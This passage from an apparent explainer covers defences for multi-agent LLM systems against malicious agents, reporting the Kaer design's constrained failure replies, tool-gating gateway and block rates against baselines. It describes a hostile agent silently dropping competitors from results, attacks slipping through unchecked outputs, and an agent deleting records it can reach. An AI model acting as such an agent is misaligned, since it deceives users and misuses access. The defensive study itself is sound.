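The client also can't take back what it has already given the compromised agent, or control what that agent does with its own tools. If a hostile hotel agent leaves competitors out of its list, the client's program will still run as planned and pass the incomplete list to the user.

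*Kaer* (Mallick, Rose and colleagues, 2026) tested a related design against agents that are malicious from the start. Its client can revise its plan when a step fails, but the failing agent can only choose a reason from a fixed list, so its reply can't contain instructions for the planner. A trusted gateway blocks any tool that the current step doesn't need. Kaer stopped 92.3% of attacks with one GPT-5.6 model and 88.0% with another. On the same models, ControlValve, an earlier defence that fixes the permitted calls before work begins, stopped 69.8% and 80.4%. An undefended system stopped 35.0% and 47.8%.

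Most of the attacks that got past Kaer came through unchecked outputs. In a further comparison, adding an LLM to check each output raised the share of blocked attacks from about 87% to 96.8% on both models. But that check depends on a model's judgement, which a careful attacker may be able to fool. Mallick and colleagues' threat model excludes an agent that misuses tools it is allowed to use, such as an account agent that deletes records it can reach. The gateway must also sit between the agent and its tools, and a client can't put one inside another company's system.
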